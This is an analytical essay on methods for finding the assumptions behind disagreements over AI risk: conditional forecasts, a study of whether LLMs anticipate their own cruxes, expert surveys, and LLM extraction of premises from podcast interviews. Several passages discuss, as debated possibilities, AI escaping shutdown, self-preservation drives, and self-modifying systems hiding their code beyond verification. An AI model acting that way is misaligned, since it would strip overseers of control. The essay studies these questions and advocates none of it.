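Conditional forecasts are hard to make, and a few of the participants' answers were impossible. For example, a participant might start at 20 per cent, give a crux even odds, and expect to move to 50 per cent if it happened. To be consistent, they would have to move to minus 10 per cent if it didn't. The researchers removed 13 answers for incoherence, 2 per cent of the total. This removes only answers that break the rules of probability, and a coherent answer can still be a bad guide to what the person would later believe.

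When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about escalating disasters, their median forecast of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37 per cent. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17 per cent, which is below their starting point, so the event that had first raised their forecast now lowered it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. Participants described their forecasts as speculative, which may be a reason to record a range for each (a belief and a plausibility) instead of a single number.

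Arithmetic partly explains the failure to find strong cruxes. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of raising it to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. Seventy years also separate 2030 from 2100, so two people who disagree about whether society will handle a superhuman AI in 2070 could learn everything about 2030 and still disagree.

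The participants also considered each crux separately, although the events are related. AI is more likely to write and release its own software in a world where it can escape shutdown. Two cruxes that each close 5 per cent of a gap might therefore close much less than 10 per cent together, or they could close more if one event changes the meaning of the other.

The institute's project on conditional trees offers one way to deal with this. It uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. In an invented extension of the earlier example, the forecaster who gave 20 per cent first considers whether dangerous capabilities will be discovered. She gives 28 per cent if they are and 16.6 per cent if they aren't. We then ask her about strict regulation on each branch.

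| First branch | Chance of strict rules | Catastrophe with rules | Catastrophe without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities found (30%) | 60% | 22% | 37% |
| None found (70%) | 20% | 15% | 17% |

The tree shows that she thinks regulation matters a great deal once dangerous capabilities appear. We would have missed this if we had asked her only about regulation, because she would have said 19 per cent with strict rules and 20.5 per cent without them. The two figures are close because governments are more likely to pass strict rules in the dangerous world, so strict rules are a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. I suspect something similar explains why required testing scored zero in the study, though the ten-minute answers can't confirm it.

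Trees soon become unmanageable because each new question doubles the number of branches. Ten questions would give more than a thousand paths. A government would have to pick the three or four questions that matter most to its choice, which is roughly what a planner does when choosing load-bearing assumptions. The tree also describes only what the forecaster believes, so it doesn't prove that the rules cause the safety.

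### Can a forecaster name a crux in advance?

Asking people for their cruxes assumes that they know what would change their minds, and the 2023 participants gave some reason to doubt that they do. Concerned forecasters often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but a few of them then lowered their estimates substantially because politicians had started paying attention.

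Researchers can test this more thoroughly with language models, because they can run the same model on the same problem many times and compare the results. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and defines a crux as a factual question on which a model's separate attempts differ and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. If the model assumes in every attempt that an airline is short of cash, the airline's cash is not a crux for that model, even if it is important to the airline.

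Researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, about 30 times each. One method was to ask a model beforehand where its forecasts would disagree. A second was to extract the cruxes from a single finished forecast, and a third was to compare finished forecasts in pairs and collect the factual questions on which they differed.

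Reber and colleagues compared the lists by grouping differently worded versions of the same question and counting the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and counted again. The models' advance predictions overlapped with their actual disagreements less than the shuffled lists overlapped with each other. For example, before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model listed free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts differed over questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

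The model may have failed to predict the cruxes for the Metaculus questions because it was given only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. But it also failed for the basketball games, where it was given the same scouting reports used for the forecasts. Reading one finished forecast helped but missed many of the cruxes. Even nine forecasts of a game may not have been enough, because the number of distinct cruxes had reached 28 and was still rising.

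Some of the mismatch may come from the kind of question each method produces. Predictions tend to be general, while two finished arguments often differ on a small point of fact. Reber and colleagues tried three definitions of when two questions count as the same, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The basketball forecasts came from a small OpenAI model and three open-weight ones, so stronger models may do better.

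Reber and colleagues describe a separate benchmark, CruxBench, which scores the crux a model names by how far a prediction market moves when the answer becomes known. The best model scored 0.016 bits, slightly better than the 0.007 bits for picking the moment at random.

A ministry that asks a chatbot which assumptions its advice depends on should therefore not rely on the answer. It would learn more by requesting the same advice a dozen times in separate sessions and noting which facts the answers disagree on. This comparison reveals only the assumptions that vary, so if all twelve answers assume that rival governments will never slow down, somebody will have to challenge that premise directly.

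Researchers could apply the same approach to people by comparing many forecasters' written reasons or automatically extracting disagreements from recorded debates. But the 2023 study allows a more direct test, because its participants have already recorded how they expected to react to more than thirty events. Once it is known whether those events happened, the institute can ask for new forecasts and check how well people predicted their own changes of mind.

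## Surveys, interviews and recorded debates

An eight-week debate among 22 people can help show why they disagree about AI, but it is expensive. A survey can reach more people at less cost, but one that asks only for probabilities won't reveal their assumptions, because two people can give a catastrophe the same odds for unrelated reasons. Some researchers have therefore asked experts what they believe about AI as well as what they expect to happen.

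### Surveys that ask for reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, whose members make forecasts in repeated waves and explain them in writing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations to find the ideas behind forecasts of fast and slow progress. They also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Getting all the experts to agree would therefore still leave about half of the uncertainty.

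In the later survey wave, where the median forecast for AGI was 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. This is close to asking which assumptions a forecast depends on.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked about beliefs more directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was also part of.

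Field based the questions on 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. A language model extracted their objections, and Field turned the top nine into statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For five of these statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average rating.

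| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
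| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. With that caveat, the safety researchers differed from the academics much more over whether people could switch off a dangerous AI than over whether it would want to survive.

Field concludes that experts' beliefs cluster into two viewpoints. In the "AI as controllable tool" view, AI systems won't have goals of their own, people can turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about the consequences. These are clusters of answers, and many respondents must have held a mixture of the two views. Field counted two answers as linked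 if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

Beliefs about control were correlated with preferences about strategy. People who wanted to build AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and people who wanted never to build it gave it 1.8. A minister could use this, because whether anybody can switch off a misbehaving system is partly an engineering question. The survey can't show which came first, though. Some respondents may favour speed because they trust the off switch, and the reverse may be true of others.

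### Does unfamiliarity explain the sceptics?

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.)

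The respondents least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

The seven safety researchers alone don't explain this gap. Judging by their average, none of them agreed with the off-switch statement. Even if all seven knew scalable oversight well, excluding them would raise the 15 per cent to only a little over 20. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which could produce the same pattern even if the reading changed no one's mind.

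Field tested whether reading affected respondents' concern by randomly assigning each of them one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration studied the case for concern for weeks and barely changed their forecasts. Unfamiliarity can't explain their skepticism, though it may explain why some machine learning researchers haven't thought much about catastrophe.

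Field acknowledges that the response rate was about 10 per cent and that people already interested in AI safety may be overrepresented. For finding assumptions, the survey's fixed list of statements is a bigger limitation. When Field asked an open question about the biggest misconception concerning catastrophic risk, one respondent replied that people expect it to come from a rogue AI, when it could come from slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Someone with this view could accept every "controllable tool" statement about the technology and still be very worried, and the nine statements would have recorded the worry but not the reason for it.

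### An assumption inside the question

A question can also introduce an assumption that respondents don't hold. LEAP's first wave gave panellists three possible levels of AI progress by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid, with no option for "none of these". In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days or weeks.

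In November 2025 a reader of the report objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. A panellist who expected AI to stall could only choose a description of substantial progress. Calling that scenario "slow" could also influence people who were unsure, by suggesting that capable household robots were the least they should expect. According to this criticism, the survey assumed that AI would keep improving and then presented the answers as evidence of how fast it would improve.

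One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would *best match* reality, so "slow" included anything slower, and that experts could understand this. Other LEAP questions covered a wider range of possibilities, and extra scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, which harms the quality of answers. The author added that a few panellists had thought the slow scenario was already here. That weakens the charge that the scenario was wildly ambitious, but it means panellists were measuring future progress from different starting points. The author conceded that the institute had to include the words "best matching" when it reported the results.

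Nobody has shown how much the missing option changed the answers, which would require giving different versions of the question to randomly chosen halves of the panel. A question's format can change answers enormously. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. LEAP reasonably treats this as a separate problem with measuring very small probabilities, but it is still a reason to test the scenario question instead of assuming that its format doesn't affect experts.

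The critics found a clearer mistake in how the institute reported the results. The question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, looking back from the end of 2030. The institute reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23 per cent, as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

Two people can give the same forecast of a panel's verdict while holding very different beliefs about AI progress. Suppose Anna is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Ben thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of a leap so obvious that the whole panel calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Asked what share of the panel will call progress rapid, both could answer 23 per cent, although Anna gives rapid progress no chance. Ben could also defend answering zero, because that is the most likely result.

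The Forecasting Research Institute accepted this criticism and changed its report. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's public announcement of the panel, now also describes the 23 per cent as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. A government commissioning a survey could avoid both problems by including an option for little or no progress and asking each respondent for their own probability.

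### How practitioners handle assumptions

Interviews let researchers ask people what they mean, which questionnaires don't. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who build, manage or assess machine learning systems. The researchers advertised in online AI communities and chose the participants from 52 volunteers. Thirteen were engineers or data scientists, five were managers, and the others included designers and ethicists. Eighteen lived in the global North and one worked for a government. Because the participants volunteered for an hour's conversation about assumptions, they probably take the subject more seriously than their colleagues do.

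Some participants saw assumptions as fixed starting points outside their technical work. One developer's most basic assumption was that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers", because without it there would be no work to do. Others connected assumptions with particular decisions about data, models or business goals. These assumptions are easier to examine because their purpose is clear, but teams also have a stronger incentive to rationalise them when the work depends on them.

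Most teams looked for assumptions only after something odd had happened. One technical lead described taking some features of the data for granted and checking them only after the model performed suspiciously well. This approach works only when the failure is visible, because a team that gets the mediocre result it expected has no reason to check its assumptions.

Even procedures meant to expose assumptions could hide them. A designer who worked with state organisations described a risk questionnaire that led to a written plan for controlling the risks it found. Colleagues complained that a team could propose a horrific system and pass by promising to mitigate the harm. In another project, a scientist replaced numerical confidence scores with "high", "medium" and "low" because non-technical users read too much into the difference between 0.95 and 0.97. The labels removed that false precision,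 but users could still misunderstand what "high" meant.

Teams also recorded assumptions badly. Participants said that people forget an assumption unless they write it down when they notice it, and one participant would condense assumptions into neat statements and later forget what they meant. A lead data scientist treated the safety reports that accompany language models like "terms and conditions". A better list of a model's assumptions won't much help people who build on the model but skip the document containing the list.

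Mothilal and colleagues propose recording an assumption with the argument it belongs to. The *target* is what someone is trying to achieve or show, and the assumption is a *premise* that supports it. The analyst looks for three kinds of premise: what the person takes the target to mean, why this action is better than the alternatives, and how the action will achieve the target. The analyst also notes whether anyone stated each premise.

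Mothilal and colleagues take their example from Google's technical report on PaLM 2, an earlier language model. Asked on a standard form whether it had given priority to any group when recruiting the people who label data, Google answered "No". Taking inclusive hiring as the target, the researchers find three unstated premises: the available workers already represent everyone equally, doing nothing is better than adjusting the balance, and hiring is inclusive if no group gets priority. Someone who rejects the first premise has little reason to accept the third.

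The same framework works for Pace, whose target is to avoid releasing dangerous models.

| Kind of premise | What Pace assumes |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the target | Outside checks can tell a dangerous model from a safe one |
| Choice of action | Slowing training does more good than spending the same money and political effort on defences |
| How the action works | Researchers use the extra months to make models safer |

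The imagined Pace group in the SAST exercise missed the first of these because it listed no evaluators among its stakeholders. This is a useful result for ten minutes' work, but Mothilal and colleagues have not tested whether their framework helps people find more or better assumptions.

The PaLM 2 example also shows the main danger of the approach, which is that an analyst who fills the gaps in someone else's argument can end up criticising an argument that nobody made. Here, the interviewers themselves supplied the argument they criticised. Google's staff may have written "No" because they had never considered who labels the data, in which case they held none of the three premises. A researcher can ask 22 participants what they meant, but asking hundreds of recorded speakers is much harder.

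### Extracting premises from a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to find stated and unstated premises in recorded conversations. It covers almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast's interviews often last two or three hours, and its guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives.

At each stage, a DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model work separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares their output with the source and decides on the final version. The models first summarise what each guest said about the effects and risks of AI. They then identify the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, sort the premises into the same five kinds as the assumptions in the September dispute, and record how they fit together. If the argument needs a step that the guest never stated, the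 models add it as an implicit premise. Koçak and colleagues justify this by assuming that speakers intend their arguments to be coherent, whether or not they are being honest.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is very pessimistic about AI, provides a good example. The models extracted his conclusion that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. They found eight premises:

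- A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
- Permanent control of superintelligence would need a comparable "perpetual safety machine".
- Guaranteeing permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it that way for a century or more.
- *Nobody has ever created complex software and kept it free of bugs indefinitely.*
- AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will interact with malicious people.
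- Existential risks allow no second chance.
- Formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, can approach certainty but never reach it.
- A system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, so nobody can guarantee its properties.

Yampolskiy stated all of these except the one in italics, which the models added. The addition is fair because, without it, a listener could reply that writing bug-free software is difficult but programmers sometimes manage it.

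The models then compared this argument with one from Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. They found seven conflicts and classified three as roots, meaning that these three don't depend on any of the others. The first is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones and make failures recoverable. The third is whether the usual pattern of countermeasures catching up with new technologies holds when a mistake can't be undone.

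The models' conclusion that the other four conflicts would disappear if the two men agreed about the first root seems doubtful. Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve slowly and still say that no amount of verification gives certainty. The models' description of the first root is broad enough to include whether AI is controllable at all, which makes the other four conflicts look more dependent on it than they are.

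Koçak and colleagues describe this as a disagreement without a clash of values, because both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. But neither extracted argument contains a premise about values, and an important one may be missing. An engineer can admit that nobody can guarantee an aircraft will never crash and still call flying safe. Similarly, someone who considers a small enough risk acceptable could accept both Yampolskiy's point that permanent safety has no guarantee and LeCun's that the risk is manageable. How small the risk must be is a question of values, and a government choosing between Pace and Accelerate has to answer it.

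### What speakers leave out

The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI risk in the interviews. The arguments for 76.0 per cent of them contained at least one implicit premise. Speakers were much more likely to leave out some kinds of premise than others.

| Kind of premise | Share left implicit |
|---|---|
| Value | 42.5% |
| Definition | 39.7% |
| Cause | 32.3% |
| Present or past fact | 9.1% |
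| Forecast | 4.9% |

Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers leave out values and definitions because they think these are obvious or uncontroversial. If so, people looking for hidden assumptions should spend less time on dates and statistics, which experts volunteer, and more on what experts mean by words such as "safe" and what they think is worth protecting.

A strict enough analyst can find a gap in almost any argument, so the 76.0 per cent figure depends on how strictly the models judged completeness as well as on how people argue. The differences between the kinds of premise are probably more reliable than the total, but they would also change if the models supplied missing value premises more readily than missing factual ones.

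Arguments for pessimistic conclusions were slightly longer, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for optimistic ones. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group seemed more willing to trust long chains of reasoning, but a difference of less than half a premise is weak evidence that this willingness divides the two sides.

### Where opposing arguments conflict

Koçak and colleagues then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They used the models to test whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82.0 per cent of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 36.9 per cent of the 2,358 pairs on employment, and 25.7 per cent of the 1,030 pairs on AI's effect on human relationships.

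The last figure means that about three-quarters of the apparent opponents on relationships weren't contradicting each other's conclusions. One guest might say that AI companions comfort isolated old people, and another that some young people will prefer them to human partners. A government could accept both claims and write rules for each group. In the argument about extinction, the government would usually have to decide who was right, or choose a strategy that works either way.

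For each contradiction, the models looked for conflicting premises and identified the roots. The next table groups the roots by kind of claim, with the expected share in brackets. Koçak and colleagues calculated that share by assuming that speakers clash over each kind of premise in proportion to how often they use it.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
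| Cause | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

(The 33.4 per cent covers all the conflicts about relationships, including those that depend on others.)

Guests who disagreed about extinction mostly had different beliefs about how AI works and what will happen. The most common optimistic causal argument was that no credible route to superintelligence exists in the near term. Other optimists argued that AI lacks harmful drives because it is designed by people rather than evolved. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for people. This disagreement resembles Field's division between tools and agents, which is some reassurance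 that the division isn't an artifact of either method.

The argument about jobs depended most on forecasts, especially on whether new work will replace the old as it did after earlier inventions. Some individual disputes mixed forecasts with values. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about who would gain, whether the damage would correct itself, and how much is owed to the people harmed when the economy is better off on average.

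Relationships were the only topic on which values and definitions caused more conflict than expected. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman thought real human contact was preferable but didn't dispute her measurements, so better data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement. The topic had only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so chance could explain the extra conflict.

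Speakers often cite a fact because they expect nobody to challenge it, as Yampolskiy did with perpetual motion. There was therefore little reason to expect facts to cause conflict in proportion to their use, and the small number of disputes about them is not very surprising. The comparison between topics doesn't depend on that expectation and is the more useful result.

Koçak and colleagues point out that people can update their forecasts as evidence accumulates. Waiting for more evidence makes sense in the argument about jobs, because a government can watch employment and change course. It is a poor way to settle the argument about extinction, because one side says the decisive evidence would arrive too late to use.

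### How far to trust the extraction

To check the models' work, two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 randomly chosen summaries and then reviewed the models' extractions from the same summaries. In November 2025, at least one reviewer was only partly satisfied with 11 of the models' 109 reasoning chains, and the reviewers reported that the models had missed some arguments. In a second check, on output from June 2026, both reviewers fully accepted 196 of 200 chains. They had minor complaints about the other four and found nothing fabricated.

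That is a good result, but the task was narrower than it appears. The students compared the chains with summaries written by language models, so they would not have noticed if a summary misrepresented the interview. They also judged finished answers, which is easier than producing them and makes it tempting to agree. The second check used the same 30 summaries as the first, but by then they yielded nearly twice as many chains, so counts such as the 1,943 conclusions depend heavily on the version of the method.

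The students checked only the extraction. For the later stages, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed. All three models agreed on whether two conclusions contradicted each other in 86.4 per cent of pairs about existential risk and 73.1 per cent of pairs about relationships. The first two models both matched the final decision on which conflicts about existential risk were roots 72.5 per cent of the time. This agreement is encouraging, but models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Before relying on the 82.0 per cent figure, a government would want people to judge a few hundred of the pairs.

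The thousands of comparisons also reuse a smaller set of conclusions. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk combine 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, but they don't resample speakers, so a guest who supplied several conclusions still counts several times. Their margins of error may therefore be somewhat too narrow.

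They answer the worry about hidden values by noting that their method recovers values speakers leave unstated, and that the institute's months-long adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion about what drives the argument over AI risk. Both points have some merit, but both studies were mainly about what AI will do, and participants in them did not have to choose a strategy. Having to choose between earlier benefits and a lower risk of disaster would probably bring out more conflict over values.

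Koçak and colleagues note that they analyse the reasons people give for their beliefs, which may not be their actual reasons. A chief executive on a popular podcast is also addressing customers, investors and regulators. He may explain why his company's models are safe without mentioning that a rival's release date worries him. People can speak more freely in anonymous surveys and confidential interviews, although they still won't report motives they haven't admitted to themselves.

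The podcast also includes only people Fridman invites. Residents who object to data centres, on whom Accelerate partly depends, have little chance of an interview. Many of them speak at local planning hearings, and researchers could run the same extraction on the transcripts. They would first have to revise and retest their instructions to the models, which Koçak and colleagues say is necessary for any new material.

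Whatever the material, people are the best judges of whether they hold the implicit premises attributed to them. LeCun or a resident of a town with a new data centre could read the extracted argument in five minutes and cross out anything they don't believe.

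## Joint statements and crisis exercises

Opponents who write an article together can remove any sentence they don't believe before it is published, whereas a podcast guest can't correct an argument that a language model extracts from an old interview. The joint article is therefore a good record of what both sides will accept in public, but a poorer one of what divides them, because they can leave out the hardest subjects. Officials in a crisis exercise are less able to avoid those subjects, since they have about two hours to recommend a response and their colleagues can ask them to defend it.

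### Eleven points of agreement

In April 2025, two essays on the future of AI reached many more readers than their authors expected. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others described progress that speeds up sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to bring gradual change, as electricity and the internet did.

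That July, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they couldn't. The best-scoring crux in the earlier adversarial collaboration was also expected to narrow the gap by only about a point. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended the workshop, then drafted a statement from his conversations with the two teams. The teams rewrote it until it represented their views and published it in Asterisk in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

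Much of the article depends on the term "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do almost everything they do faster and more cheaply. The table gives the main claims and the conditions each side attached.

| Both teams agree | Narayanan and Kapoor add | The AI 2027 authors add |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and would not be one if strong AGI came within a decade | Strong AGI needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace | AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI |
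| AI systems will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | High scores won't make the real jobs easy to automate | The gap is smaller than that, and some benchmarks are good evidence about automating research |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | They don't expect it any time soon | They agree "only barely", with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people need ways to control AI that work without it | Such controls will help to manage the effects of AI | Such controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman |
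| Rapid gains in capability would be dangerous if they happened in secret | Outside bottlenecks could hold back self-improvement | Self-improvement will probably lead to an explosion of capabilities |

They also agree that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers and outside researchers should have legal protection. They want governments to hire people who can follow the technology. They oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, although the AI 2027 team might accept this later for systems that have been rigorously shown to be safe. Both teams think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but they don't recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

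In the first row of the table, the two teams agree on an if-then claim. This doesn't settle whether or when the condition will be met, which is most of what they argue about. They might not even agree that it had been met, because Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings. If a laboratory announced strong AGI, they could deny that anything in a laboratory qualifies.

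Each group in the three-strategy example could quote the article to support its strategy. The Pace group would point to the auditors and the unsolved alignment problem, the Accelerate group to the benefits of wide use, and the Resilience group to a remark that using AI helps defenders prepare for attacks. None of the eleven points settles whether a government should slow frontier training.

Officials who disagree widely about forecasts can still agree on some policies, though not all. In an invented example, one official gives strong AGI within a decade a 50 per cent chance and another gives it 5 per cent. Compulsory audits have drawbacks of 1 point and benefits of 40 points if strong AGI arrives and 2 if it doesn't. The first official expects a net gain of 20 points and the second a gain of 2.9, so both want audits. A year's slowdown has drawbacks of 10 points and benefits of 100 if strong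 AGI arrives but none otherwise. The first official expects to gain 40 points from it and the second to lose 5. Joint statements will tend to contain policies like the audits, whose drawbacks are small enough that people with very different forecasts can support them.

### The argument over a middle ground

The two teams had been arguing in public before they wrote together. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 side disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses but still called the pair "maybe 75% allies". The reply listed transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation as policies that both sides already supported. Much of the agreement on policy therefore came before the joint article, so the workshop and redrafting did not produce it. The joint article mainly added the shared forecasts and the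 conditions on them.

Many readers looked for a position halfway between the essays. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that such a position is surprisingly hard to find because the two sides have different beliefs about cause and effect. In their account, a new capability affects society only after many steps, in which developers turn models into products, users learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments needn't worry as much about how fast laboratories develop it.

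The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace, and thinks the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for approval from a hospital committee or licensing board. If that research leads to superintelligence, the laboratory can use the superintelligence to overcome the other bottlenecks.

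Compromising on dates doesn't help with a disagreement like this. If one side expects superintelligence in the 2030s, a compromise date of 2060 still assumes that improving AI's technical design will produce it, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. The sides also name different cruxes. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, was surprised that the Normal Technology essay barely mentioned recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor had said little about it because they think it can't remove bottlenecks outside the AI system, though they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it is achieved.

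But Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what looks like a coherent middle position. Their economic argument is that AI spreads slowly, and their safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it. They say these arguments barely overlap and that a reader can accept one without the other. An official could therefore believe that hospitals and factories will take decades to adopt AI and that a laboratory could lose control of a system next year. That official would have a reason to choose Pace and little reason to fear that a slowdown would do much economic harm.

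The two sides even disagree about how doctors use AI today. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which a majority used AI, but that figure included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The surveys may have asked about different uses. A single survey that defined each use and asked how often doctors relied on it could settle much of this disagreement, and would be more useful than another debate about 2035.

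Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about what evidence justifies action, and a survey can't settle that dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero, and they consider probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. The AI Futures Project objects that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an ordinary risk. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts of a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40 per cent. This is a fair objection to drawing a sharp line between the two kinds of risk, although a 2.5-fold spread is small compared with the gap between the two sides in the adversarial collaboration.

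The joint article does not address this dispute or non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit powerful AI to a few actors. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject non-proliferation because they think it weakens resilience. The AI Futures Project defends some forms of it, such as treaties under which the United States and China both slow down. A minister choosing between Pace and Resilience would most need the two teams' help on this question.

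### The agreed forecasts in 2026

The benchmark forecast is on track so far. The joint authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with standard supporting software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The joint authors expected a single system to succeed without tuning for each task, so the lower score is probably the fairer measure. The benchmark isn't saturated yet by that measure, but the forecast has at least another year to run.

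Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about benchmarks look justified too. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Models had also seen some of the problems in training.

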